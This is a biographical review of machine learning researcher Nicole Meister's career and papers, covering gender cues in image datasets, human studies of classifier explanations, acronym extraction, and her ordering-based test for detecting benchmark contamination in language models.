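# The career and research of Nicole Meister

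## Education, research posts and collaborators

Nicole Meister is a machine learning researcher who mainly studies ways to check datasets and models. She studied electrical and computer engineering at Princeton University, where she researched computer vision. In 2022 she began a PhD at Stanford University, where she moved on to language models. Her papers cover gender cues in photographs, explanations of classifiers' decisions, leaked test questions, the sources behind a model's answers, and whether a model can reproduce a group's opinions.

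Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. An image classifier, for example, learns from a large collection of labeled pictures to give a new picture a label, such as "bicycle". A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, and one that predicts well enough can also answer questions and write. Researchers score and compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Training data usually contains far more pictures or pages than anyone can look through. A classifier can rely on a pattern that its makers never intended, and a language model's training data may include a benchmark's questions, in which case a high score is weak evidence of ability. Most of Meister's main papers propose a test for a problem of this kind.

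### Princeton and the earlier posts

Meister's CV lists a Bachelor of Science in Engineering (BSE) from Princeton, dated 2018–2022, with minors in computer science, robotics and cognitive science. Her home page lists only the cognitive science and robotics minors. The home page is probably the better guide to what she completed, because its newest news item is from January 2024, while the CV's newest entries are from around the end of 2021, before she graduated.

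Meister began doing research two years before university. From June 2016 to December 2018 she was an intern at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, where she worked under Will Gray Roncal on predicting how multiple sclerosis would progress in individual patients. To make the predictions more accurate, she grouped similar patients using k-means, a standard clustering method. She reports that the models could predict a patient's walking time to within a second. The work led to a 2019 poster at ACTRIMS, a multiple sclerosis conference. She is also the first-listed author of a 2017 conference paper on deep learning for X-ray images.

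In the summer of 2019 she worked under Iain Couzin at the Max Planck Institute for Collective Behaviour in Konstanz, Germany. There she wrote a toolkit that finds and classifies contact between locusts in video, and used it to look for evidence for the theory that locusts are cannibalistic.

The following summer she joined Engineers for Exploration, a research program at the University of California San Diego, working remotely under Ryan Kastner. (Her CV lists the "University of San Diego", a different institution.) She told Baxt (2021), a news writer for the university, that conservation groups with large mangrove sites have trouble tracking the mangroves' growth (*CSE Research Sets Up Two Students for NCWIT Collegiate Award*). Her web application uses drone photographs of a site to estimate how much of it is mangrove. Scientists can use it without knowing how to code, according to Engineers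 for Exploration's *2021 NCWIT Award Finalist*, and Meister adds that conservation groups in Jamaica used it. The project made her a finalist for the Collegiate Award of the National Center for Women in Information Technology. She gives the year as 2020, while the two San Diego pages give 2021.

Meister had already worked with three quite different kinds of images when she joined Princeton's Visual AI Lab in October 2020 under Olga Russakovsky, a computer science professor. For her first project there, a replication, she and two other students rebuilt from scratch a published method that keeps a classifier from relying too heavily on an object's usual surroundings. *ReScience C*, a journal for replications, published their report, one of 23 accepted out of 82. She later designed and ran studies of how well people understand explanations of vision models. The lab lists her 2021–2022 senior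 thesis as *Towards Interpretable and Fair Computer Vision*.

Most of her early co-authors also came from the lab. As of April 2024, her entry in dblp, a large computer science bibliography, listed nine distinct works from 2021 to 2023. Four of them came from the Princeton group. Russakovsky co-authored all four, and Sunnie S. Y. Kim, Vikram Ramaswamy and Ruth Fong each co-authored three. Kim is now a research scientist at Apple, while Ramaswamy and Fong teach at Princeton. Like Meister, several of the others moved to Stanford, where, according to the Princeton Visual AI Lab, Sharon Zhang and Dora Zhao started doctorates and Angelina Wang became a postdoctoral scholar.

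Meister also worked for Novametrics from December 2020 to February 2021, analyzing how child marriage relates to measures of human trafficking. She co-wrote a paper on Bangladesh based on that work, and the findings went to the US embassy there. In June 2020 she founded Data Science for Social Good, a free six-week online course for high school students. She taught it for 20 hours a week, mentored 21 students from underrepresented groups, and in its second year recruited ten former students to help run it.

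### Adobe Research and the acronym work

In May 2021 Meister started a remote internship in the natural language group at Adobe Research, advised by Franck Dernoncourt. The group was building tools to help people read difficult documents, including ones with unfamiliar acronyms. Someone new to "PDF", for example, needs its long form, "Portable Document Format". Pouran Ben Veyseh, Meister and colleagues (2021) explained in the post *Adobe Research Wins Best Paper Award for Helping Readers Understand Acronyms* that a program can supply the long form in two ways. It can find the long form in the document if the writer has spelled it out there (acronym extraction), or otherwise choose the right meaning from a dictionary of candidates (disambiguation). Meister co-wrote this post but not the prize-winning paper it describes.

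Her own project was SmartAcronyms, a reading assistant for Adobe's Acrobat software. It collects a document's acronyms into a glossary and shows an acronym's definition when the reader hovers over it. Meister reports 95% accuracy, but the figure is hard to interpret because she doesn't name the documents used or define what counted as a correct answer. She also says she made the extraction method 21 times more efficient with no loss of precision or recall. To make the case for the feature to product managers, she ran ten user studies and measured how common acronyms are in collections of text. Adobe selected her to present the project to its chief executive, and Adobe Research gave her a $10,000 scholarship. It is unclear whether Adobe released the tool to customers.

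The dataset from the internship is much better documented. Pouran Ben Veyseh, Meister and colleagues (2022) built *MACRONYM* because nearly all earlier work on acronym extraction used English texts from science and medicine. Methods built on such texts tend to look for capital letters and matching initials, but Persian and Arabic have no capitals, and initials are a less reliable clue in Danish legal documents. The dataset has 27,200 sentences in English, Spanish, French, Danish, Persian and Vietnamese. The legal sentences come from United Nations records and, for Danish, the proceedings of the European Parliament. The scientific sentences come from English papers on language processing and from computer science theses in Persian and Vietnamese.

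For each language, the team trained and tested candidates from the freelance site Upwork, then hired two native speakers. The two marked the acronyms and long forms separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed. Their agreement before discussion was between 0.78 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Annotators often disagreed about Persian and Vietnamese sentences in which the long form was translated but the acronym still used the English initials. Some marked these acronyms and others ignored them, and the team decided to count them.

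Pouran Ben Veyseh and colleagues then compared a system of handwritten rules with two multilingual language models, mBERT and XLMR, which they trained further to label each word. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of real items that are found. On English legal text, the rules scored 17 and the better language model scored 62. On Danish, the scores were 9 and 50. Performance fell considerably when a model was trained in one language and tested in another. XLMR scored 55 on Spanish legal text after training on Spanish, 40 after training on English legal text, and 37 after training on English scientific text. These scores are not directly comparable with the 95% for SmartAcronyms, because the measure and the documents differ, but they suggest that acronym extraction was far from solved.

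The team's method of choosing sentences makes the dataset somewhat less useful for its stated purpose. To avoid paying annotators for sentences without acronyms, the team kept only those English, French, Spanish and Danish sentences that contained a mostly capitalized word and a run of words whose initials matched it. That filter favors the pattern the team considers less dependable outside scientific English, so unusual acronyms are likely to be rarer in the data than in real documents. The Persian and Vietnamese sentences skipped the filter, and many of them have an acronym with no long form. This is why the simple rules did so well there, scoring 61 on Persian against 63 for the best model. Those two sets are also small, and the team held back only a tenth of each for testing, so the Vietnamese scores are based on about 80 sentences and the Persian scores on about 100.

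MACRONYM appeared in 2022 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. dblp lists two other Adobe papers by Meister from that year, one on extracting key phrases and one on a pair of public competitions in acronym extraction and disambiguation. Dernoncourt co-wrote all three, as did Amir Pouran Ben Veyseh and Thien Huu Nguyen of the University of Oregon. Meister's CV also mentions creating the largest available dataset for acronym disambiguation, but doesn't name it. It can't be MACRONYM, which is for extraction, but it may be the data for the disambiguation competition.

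### Stanford

The Princeton Visual AI Lab lists Meister as starting an "ELE PhD" (electrical engineering) at Stanford in 2022. She does her research in the Stanford Natural Language Processing Group. On her home page, she names Tatsunori Hashimoto and Carlos Guestrin as her advisers and describes herself as a graduate research fellow of the US National Science Foundation, but gives no year for the fellowship.

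Both advisers are computer scientists interested in whether people can trust a model. In his profile at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, Hashimoto says he uses statistical tools to make machine learning more robust, particularly in the worst case. Guestrin has spent more of his career on software that other people build with. According to Stanford University's *Carlos Ernesto Guestrin*, he co-founded the machine learning company Turi and became a senior director at Apple after Apple bought it. His team released XGBoost, a widely used program for making predictions from tables of data, and LIME, which explains a classifier's individual predictions. Meister had also studied explanation at Princeton.

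Her first two Stanford papers both date from 2023. She wrote one, about detecting leaked test questions, with Hashimoto, Yonatan Oren, Niladri Chatterji and Faisal Ladhak. The other, written with Guestrin, Theodora Worledge, Judy Hanwen Shen and Caleb Winston, is about tracing the sources of a model's answers. ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper with Hashimoto for an oral presentation in 2024, a distinction she says went to the top 1.2% of papers.

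On her home page, Meister writes of building "fair and robust AI systems", with a focus on accommodating the plural values of the people who use language models, but she doesn't mention evaluation. Wonderfest, a science outreach organization in the San Francisco Bay Area, describes her aim in its 2025 profile *Nicole Meister* as building methods and evaluation tools so that models already in use are reliable and safe, with no mention of fairness or plural values. These differences are weak evidence of a change of direction, because the home page text is undated and Wonderfest writes for the general public. Judging by the papers, Wonderfest's description better fits her work on leaked questions, while her own better fits her work on gender cues and group opinions.

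Wonderfest chose Meister as one of its Science Envoys for 2025, a role for PhD students who show promise at explaining science to the public. In the program's tenth year, according to Wonderfest's *Science Envoy Program*, envoys were to attend monthly workshops from September to May on skills such as public speaking, improvisation and using visual aids, then give a paid talk to a live audience and an unpaid interview on a San Francisco radio station. The terms may have differed slightly in Meister's year.

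Meister's talk, "Has ChatGPT Memorized the Internet?", drew on the research on leaked test questions. Wonderfest's *Ask a Science Envoy* announced it for Tuesday, May 13, at a tavern in Novato, California, on a free program with a biologist who tracks poison frogs. The notice has no year, but May 13 was a Tuesday in 2025. No recording of the talk or radio interview with her seems to be online.

The public record of her career also ends around that spring. Wonderfest described her as a third-year PhD student, which fits a start in 2022, and her newest known paper, on whether language models reproduce the opinions of a group, appeared at the language-processing conference NAACL in 2025. No post or paper from late 2025 or 2026 has been found. The online lists are poor evidence either way. ML Anthology's page for her stops at the 2024 ICLR paper and omits the NAACL one. In 2026 Stanford University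 did not list her among Guestrin's advisees, but she has two advisers and may be listed under the other. An American doctorate often takes five years or more, so she could well still be at Stanford.

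## Princeton work on gender cues in images and on explanations of classifiers

At Princeton, Meister studied both image classifiers that rely on the wrong part of a picture and explanations supposed to help people notice when a classifier is wrong.

Her first project, the replication, examined how image classifiers rely on an object's surroundings. In the test pictures of COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday photographs, skis appear with a person 984 times and without one only 9 times, so a classifier may miss skis leaning against a wall. In 2020 Krishna Kumar Singh and colleagues proposed two remedies. One discourages the classifier from using the same region of a picture to recognize both an object and its usual companion. The other splits the classifier's internal features in two and trains only one half on pictures where the object appears without its companion. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object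 by Its Context* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the replication. Meister, the third of its four authors, and her colleagues had no original code and spent about four months rebuilding the experiments. On COCO-Stuff, the first remedy raised the classifier's precision on objects out of context from 23.9 to 26.9, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the second raised it to 28.1. Both results were close to the published ones, but the first remedy worked only with one setting at ten times its published value. On a set of animal pictures, the second remedy slightly lowered the score, from 19.5 to 19.2, whereas Singh's team had reported a rise from 19.4 to 20.8. A much cruder method, removing every training picture that showed an object with its usual companion, had the highest out-of-context precision on COCO-Stuff, at 29.0, but scored about five points below the ordinary classifier when the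 companion was present.

### Gender cues in photographs

Gender can mislead a classifier in much the same way. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) reports that women appear cooking twice as often as men in one collection of photographs, and that classifiers trained on it predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men. The researchers then balanced the COCO photographs so that each labeled object appeared about equally often with men and with women, but the classifiers exaggerated the link with gender as much as before. They attributed this to things in the pictures that nobody had labeled. For example, if children often appear in cooking scenes, and more often with women than with men, a classifier can use the children to predict cooking and will still predict it too often for women.

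Since balancing didn't work, several groups tried to hide gender from the classifier, an approach called fairness through blindness. The simplest version is to blur or black out the people. In *Women also Snowboard* (2018), Hendricks, Burns and colleagues trained a captioning model to give male and female words equal probability when the person is covered. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier against a second network, which was trained to predict gender from the classifier's internal features. Training rewarded the classifier for recognizing objects and penalized it when the second network predicted gender well, so the classifier gradually discarded information that revealed gender.

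In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), Meister, Dora Zhao and colleagues tested whether this kind of removal can work. Meister and Zhao, both Princeton students when they did the work, contributed equally. The team presented the paper in October 2023 at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference. They define a gender artifact as a visual cue correlated with gender that a classifier can learn and a person can interpret. A sports field or a handbag could count, but the value of a single pixel would not, even if it correlated with gender.

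To test for gender cues, they alter every picture in the same way, for example by blacking out the people, train a classifier to predict the gender label from the altered pictures, and try it on new pictures with the same alteration. If the classifier does better than chance, the alteration has left at least one gender cue in place. They used COCO and a second large collection, OpenImages. For COCO they took the label from the captions. Two of a picture's five captions had to contain a word such as "woman" or "man", and they dropped pictures whose captions contained both kinds. For OpenImages they used labels from annotators who had recorded the gender they perceived.

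The score is the AUC, or area under the ROC curve. It is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen picture labeled female as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen picture labeled male. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. About 69% of the COCO pictures have a male label, so a program that always answered "male" would be right 69% of the time, but its AUC would be 50%.

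| What the classifier could see | COCO (AUC, %) | OpenImages (AUC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4 | 81.1 |
| Everything except the face | 92.0 | 79.8 |
| The person on a black background | 92.7 | – |
| The person's silhouette only | 74.8 | – |
| The background, with the person's outline blacked out | 79.6 | – |
| The background, with a black rectangle over the person | 70.8 | 63.1 |
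| The rectangle only, on a black background | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| A list of the labeled objects, with no picture | 75.4 | 63.3 |
| The picture in color at 7 × 7 pixels | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| The picture in gray at 28 × 28 pixels | 51.9 | – |
| The average red, green and blue values | 58.0 | 59.1 |

Covering up the people in a picture still leaves a good deal of information about gender. When a black rectangle hides the person's face, hair, clothes and outline in COCO pictures but leaves the rest of the scene, the classifier still ranks a random pair of pictures correctly about 71 times in 100. Part of this comes from the rectangle itself, because people labeled female tend to fill more of the frame (18% of the picture on average, against 13% for people labeled male). But the figure for the rectangle alone is only 58.0, so much of the remaining signal must come from the background.

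Color is a surprisingly good cue. At 28 × 28 pixels the classifier scored 61.9 in color but was close to chance in gray, and it scored 58.0 from just three numbers giving the average color. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups of people with lighter skin. Pose is also a cue, since the classifier scored 64.8 with only the positions of 17 points on the body. It still scored 58.0 after the team centered the poses and made them the same size. The objects in COCO that most strongly predicted a male label included skateboards, ties and snowboards, while hair driers, handbags and teddy bears predicted a female one. With ten objects chosen at random, the classifier still scored 58.0.

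The COCO results barely changed when the team balanced the numbers of men and women, or when they started from a classifier whose earlier training pictures contained no people. The evidence from OpenImages is weaker. The rectangle alone scored 62.2 there and the rectangle with the background scored 63.1, so the background may have added little, although the gap was wider, 59.7 against 63.3, when the team averaged five training runs. Some of the objects that predict gender labels are also odd, with shotguns and ambulances predicting a female label and bathtubs a male one. Some of these objects are probably so rare that a few pictures determine the result.

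The team also retrained a method from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* that deletes parts of the picture itself, and recorded what it deleted. Only 23.2% of the deleted pixels belonged to people. The rest came from the background, and the method removed about a fifth of the background on average. Meister and colleagues conclude that removing gender also removes information that a classifier needs to recognize objects.

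The 76.8% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If a person fills less than a fifth of a typical picture, a method that deleted pixels at random would also take most of them from the background. The paper also suggests, not quite fairly, that the method's inventors assumed backgrounds were free of gender cues, since their own example was children in cooking scenes. They had also found that deleting parts of the picture lowered the F1 score for object recognition only slightly, from 53.8 to 52.8.

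More importantly, the deletion hardly worked. Wang and colleagues could still guess gender correctly from the classifier's answers about objects 68.5% of the time, down from 70.5%, when chance is 50%. Their best version, which acts on the classifier's internal features, lowered this to 64.9%. These figures support Meister's main conclusion better than the pixel count does.

Meister and colleagues conclude that removing gender artifacts from such datasets is "largely infeasible" and that researchers should build methods that are robust to them. They recommend reporting a model's accuracy separately for each group and using "fairness-aware" models that take gender into account explicitly, for example by training a separate classifier for each group. A drawback of separate classifiers is that someone has to assign a gender to every person in every new picture.

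The labels are the most serious weakness of the study. They are binary, and they record what a stranger perceived. The COCO labels also come from people who could see the whole picture. If a caption writer calls a bundled-up snowboarder a man because of the snowboard, the snowboard will predict the label whether or not it indicates anything about the person. Meister and her co-authors accept much of this. They write that their setup legitimizes a binary idea of gender that can harm trans and non-binary people, that calling their classifier a "gender artifact model" doesn't change what it is, and that they don't condone automated gender recognition. They also argue that if a 7 × 7 blur is enough to predict "gender", the prediction may reflect something like who tends to hold umbrellas, and nobody should read much into it.

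A second objection is that a cue may be harmless even if a classifier can learn it. Meister and her coauthors agree with this too, saying that the AUC does not measure fairness, that a model trained for another task may never use these cues, and that some differences between pictures of men and women are harmless. They want the people who build a system and those affected by it to decide which cues are acceptable for a given use. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the study only shows which cues a classifier could use and doesn't establish which ones ordinary classifiers do use.

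Later work has mostly accepted the result. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) compares blurring people to deleting race from credit data but keeping zip codes. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on four datasets used to measure gender bias. With equal numbers of men and women, they could predict the gender label 71–81% of the time from only a list of objects and 58–66% of the time from only the background.

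They then tested whether the cues change what models do. They asked models that answer questions about pictures whether, for instance, the person shown was selfish, and measured bias as the difference in "yes" answers between men and women. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed one model's bias score by 20% on average, and slightly blurring the background changed the same model's score on COCO by 166%. Changes in lighting, which is only weakly linked to gender, mostly had little effect. They excluded cases where the original score was nearly zero, because percentage changes are unstable there. Across the question-answering models, a cue's strength was only loosely correlated with the size of the change (0.31). Still, this is good evidence that models respond to the cues, and Hirota and colleagues agree that a benchmark without them is not feasible.

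The best challenge to "infeasible" comes from *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024), by Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, including Zhao herself. They kept the background of each image and replaced the people. An image generator made 30 versions of each scene with a synthetic woman and 30 with a synthetic man, and filters selected the best ones. Each background then appears equally often with both genders, so it no longer predicts gender, even if nobody has labeled its contents. For one classifier trained on these pictures, a measure of how much its answers exaggerate gender information fell from 13.4 to 7.5, while precision hardly changed (66.4 to 66.0). The method doesn't fully solve the problem, and it needs the filters because image generators have gender stereotypes of their own. But the result suggests that Meister's conclusion applies more clearly to deleting the cues than to breaking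 their link with gender.

### Testing explanations on people

Explaining a classifier's decision should help show whether it relies on a handbag or a sports field, but explanations can be incomplete. *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), on which Meister is third author, presents a method for separating the part of a classifier's behavior that labeled features such as "sky" or "floor" can account for from the part they can't. Six such features were enough to match 95.7% of an indoor–outdoor classifier's answers, but labeled features matched only 46.2% of the answers when there were 16 types of scene.

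People may also be unable to use an explanation even when they have one. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2022, introduced a standard way to test this. Meister, the second author, designed and ran human studies for it. The team ran 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in all, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most participants knew little about machine learning.

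The studies compared four kinds of explanation:

- **GradCAM** takes an existing classifier and produces a heatmap of the regions that mattered most for its prediction.
- **BagNet** is a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of the picture, so its heatmap shows the actual evidence.
- **ProtoPNet** compares parts of the picture with patches it has stored from training pictures, and predicts the class with the best matches.
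- **ProtoTree** also uses stored patches, but asks about them one at a time, following a decision tree.

Participants did one of two tasks. In the agreement task, they saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the distinction task, they saw four possible predictions for the same picture, each with an explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The main studies used photographs of 200 bird species and hid the species names. Few people can tell so many species apart, so participants had to depend on the explanations.

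| Bird pictures (%) | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right option chosen, classifier correct | Right option chosen, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | – |

People believed about 60% of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even when the classifier is mistaken. The finding that people trusted wrong predictions is well supported. With GradCAM, they believed correct predictions only five percentage points more often than wrong ones, a difference too small to help much in catching errors. It is less certain that the explanations caused the trust, since some people may simply tend to agree with a computer. The study had no comparison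 group without explanations, because with the species names hidden, that group would have had nothing to judge by.

GradCAM's much higher score in the distinction task, 71.2%, doesn't show that people could spot the classifier's mistakes. Participants were right about as often, 69.2% of the time, when asked which option the classifier had chosen. When the classifier was wrong, they found the right answer only 26.4% of the time, which is about chance. The heatmaps seem to have shown people which answer the classifier favored, which helps only if the classifier is right.

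The two methods based on stored patches are meant to be easy to follow because they classify images by resemblance, but ProtoTree's similarity scores had almost no relation to what people considered similar (a correlation of 0.06). The decision tree itself doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since participants answered 86.5% of practice questions about a simple one correctly. Participants still preferred classifiers with explanations. On average, they would switch to one without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

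The comparison between methods is less reliable than the overall finding, because each study was small and individual scores varied widely. The order also changed on everyday objects, where people using GradCAM separated correct from wrong predictions by 16 points and people using BagNet by less than 2. The team also had to simplify the more complicated explanations. For example, ProtoTree can involve ten decisions, but participants made only the last two. The team says that the setup is far from real use and that an ideal study would involve experts, such as birdwatchers choosing a tool for identifying birds.

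Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticized HIVE more pointedly in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They argue that it tested only two methods based on stored patches, on a single dataset, and that people interpret fine-grained rating scales too differently for the answers to be reliable. They also object that HIVE marked each patch with a rectangle, which can include parts of the picture that the classifier didn't use. In their own study, they tested six such methods on three datasets, marked the exact regions, and had people choose the better of two patches instead of rating them.

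The point about rectangles is good and may partly explain the poor results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Davoodi and colleagues also complain that participants weren't familiar with the bird species, but that was deliberate. Their criticisms are weaker against the GradCAM and BagNet results in the distinction task, where people chose one of four options and saw heatmaps without rectangles. Those results are the strongest evidence in HIVE that an explanation can look convincing without helping anyone find a mistake.

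## Stanford work on leaked test questions and on the sources of answers

At Stanford, Meister first worked on test set contamination, in which benchmark questions leak into a model's training data. Most benchmarks are public, and developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, so the questions and answers can be included by accident. A contaminated model can then score higher just by reproducing memorized answers.

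Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how large the effect can be. They trained small models on text that included up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. Ten copies or fewer made little difference to the scores, but about 100 copies raised them close to the maximum. The advantage vanished when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Rewording may not work as well on larger models. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, deliberately leaked five benchmarks to ten models, the largest about 100 times the size of Schaeffer's. None of the 20 ways they tried of revising the questions was significantly better than no revision on all five benchmarks.

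Developers can search their training data for leaked benchmarks, but outsiders usually can't see that data and have to trust the developer's report, if there is one. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for leaks that outsiders can run. Oren led the project, and Oren, Meister and Niladri Chatterji contributed equally to the technical work. The paper was presented orally at ICLR and received one of the conference's 11 honorable mentions, a step below its five outstanding paper awards. The awards committee called the method "simple yet elegant" in *ICLR 2024 Outstanding Paper Awards* (Choi, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024).

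### How the contamination test works

The test relies on the order of a benchmark's questions. A language model gives each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the text's log-probability. If the questions are in random order, a model that has never seen the file has no basis for predicting that question 13 will follow question 12. A model that trained on the file may have learned the published order, and it will then give that order a higher log-probability than other orders.

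The simple version of the test has four steps:

1. Join the questions in their published order and get the model's log-probability for the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions *m* times and get the log-probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffled versions that score higher than the published order. Call this number *k*.
4. Calculate the p-value, *p* = (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

Suppose a tester makes 999 shuffled versions and none scores as high as the published order. Then *p* = 1/1000. If 49 score higher, *p* = 50/1000, or 0.05. For an uncontaminated model, the published order is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000. It would rank first only once in 1,000 times, so a p-value of 0.001 is good evidence that the model was trained on the file.

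With *m* shuffles, this version of the test can never produce a p-value lower than 1/(*m* + 1), so very strong evidence requires an enormous number of shuffles, and the model has to process the whole file for each one. The test also detects contamination only if the model assigns the published order a higher probability than nearly every shuffled order. A contaminated model may not do this, because models also assign some orders a higher probability for unrelated reasons, such as duplicate questions being next to each other.

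Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version that splits the file into consecutive parts, or shards. A file of 1,000 questions might become 50 shards of 20. For each shard, the tester shuffles the questions within it and subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. For an uncontaminated model, the 50 differences should average about zero. The tester then uses a t-test to check whether their average is further above zero than chance would explain.

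The sharded version is more sensitive because the published order only has to do slightly better than average in most shards. It also takes much less computation to reach a very low p-value. In one of the team's experiments, it gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ with some 50 shuffles per shard, while the simple version would have needed about 50 billion shuffles of the file. However, the sharded version's guarantee is slightly weaker, because its false-alarm rate is an approximation that improves with the number of shards, while the simple version's is exact.

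### Planted leaks and public models

To find out whether the test works, the team trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns) on Wikipedia text in which they had planted ten test sets. Most of the sets had about 1,000 questions, and together they made up less than 0.1% of the training data. The team shuffled each set before planting it, so its order was random.

| Copies planted | Test sets | p-value, simple version | p-value, sharded version |
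|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.099 to 0.544 | 0.156 to 0.478 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower |
| 50 | 3 | 0.009 | effectively 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.009 | effectively 0 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, both versions caught all seven test sets with ten or more copies and missed all three with a single copy. The sharded version's advantage was that it gave stronger evidence, which matters when someone tests many files and needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. The simple version's 0.009 is about the lowest value possible with the 100 shuffles the team used.

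Results from a second model, trained with one to seven copies of each test set, suggested that detection becomes reliable at roughly four copies, though there were only two test sets at each number of copies. Missing a single copy may not matter much, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that a few copies hardly changed scores. But they also found that even one copy made most of their models better at predicting the test text than they projected for any amount of clean training. A single copy evidently leaves a trace, so a more sensitive test may be possible. Oren and colleagues released their models so that others could look for one.

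The team then tested four public models, LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, on eight benchmarks. They used BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical papers, as a control. On seven of the benchmarks, the only p-value below 0.05 was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions. With about 30 comparisons, at least one p-value this low would occur by chance roughly 3% of the time, and the team treats the result as borderline.

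The eighth benchmark, MMLU, a collection of 57 tests on different subjects, exposed a weakness in the method. On high school world history, every model had a p-value of effectively zero, including BioMedLM, which had never seen the questions. The questions were evidently not published in random order, perhaps because neighboring questions refer to the same passage. The team dropped 14 subjects on which BioMedLM or GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, gave a positive result. The combined p-values for the other 43 were 0.014 for LLaMA2 and 0.011 for Mistral. The LLaMA2 result is consistent with its developers' report of mild contamination, but Oren and colleagues say that p-values obtained this way can't count as proof.

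They also conclude from the planted test sets that the public models probably hadn't seen most of the benchmarks more than two to ten times. This goes further than their evidence supports. They trained their own model on only 20 billion tokens, far fewer than a model like LLaMA2, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that additional fresh training text weakens the effect of a leak. Larger models also memorize more, which strengthens the effect, so it is unknown how many copies LLaMA2 would have to see before the test caught the leak.

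### What the test needs and what it misses

The test requires the log-probabilities that a model gives to text supplied by the tester, despite the "black box" in the paper's title. It won't work on a chatbot that returns only its answers.

The test also needs a benchmark whose questions were published in one fixed order that carries no information. Oren and colleagues ask the creators of new benchmarks to shuffle their questions before release and to say so. For older benchmarks, a tester has to rely on control models. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) used the test on models that answer questions about medical images. One model seemed to have memorized the order of a pathology benchmark (*p* = 0.002), but so did BLIP-2, a general-purpose model with no known training on medical questions. They concluded that the result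 came from the benchmark's grouping of questions by source slide.

On another benchmark, OmniMedVQA, all five audited models preferred the published order and BLIP-2 did not, which Xu and colleagues regard as good evidence of a leak. One of their own checks casts doubt on this, because the same five models, but not BLIP-2, also preferred an order sorted by answer length, which they are very unlikely to have seen in training. BLIP-2 may respond less to patterns in the order, which would make it a poor control. Good controls are also becoming hard to find. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 models and 11 benchmarks, and for nine of the benchmarks every model was too recent to serve as a clean comparison.

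The leak has to preserve the order of the questions. If the training data contains them in a different order, or scattered over separate web pages, the model can't memorize the published order. Reworded questions are a problem for other methods too. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) leaked 200 questions to a small model in several forms, then measured how differently it treated leaked and unseen questions. The difference was 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with their words jumbled. Leaking only the answers produced no measurable difference.

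Shihab and colleagues also explain why a negative result is hard to interpret. The chance of catching a leak depends on the share of questions that leaked, the number of questions tested and how differently the model treats questions it has seen. They estimate the smallest share that a test would catch 80% of the time as about 2.5 / (*e*√*n*), where *n* is the number of questions and *e* is the difference between seen and unseen questions in standard deviations. With 1,000 questions and *e* = 0.5, this is about 16%, so a test could easily miss a leak of 100 questions. Even this estimate may be optimistic, because when they used the formula to choose small samples that should have had an 80% chance of detection, the actual rates in nine trials were between 1% and 74%. They studied methods that score each question separately, so the numbers don't apply to the ordering test, but its negative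 results are also hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues, for example, used the ordering test and two other methods to choose the "uncontaminated" models for their experiment. Passing all three makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Newer methods haven't clearly replaced the ordering test. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of them on 25 models and got the right answer in only 201 of 335 cases. One compares the benchmark with similar text that the model hasn't seen, and it gave false alarms when the two kinds of text differed. The study didn't include the ordering test, which avoids this problem because it compares a benchmark with shuffled copies of itself. Another approach, DyePack, adds marker questions to a benchmark before release and flags models that respond to them. Xu and colleagues point out that it can't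 help with benchmarks that are already public.

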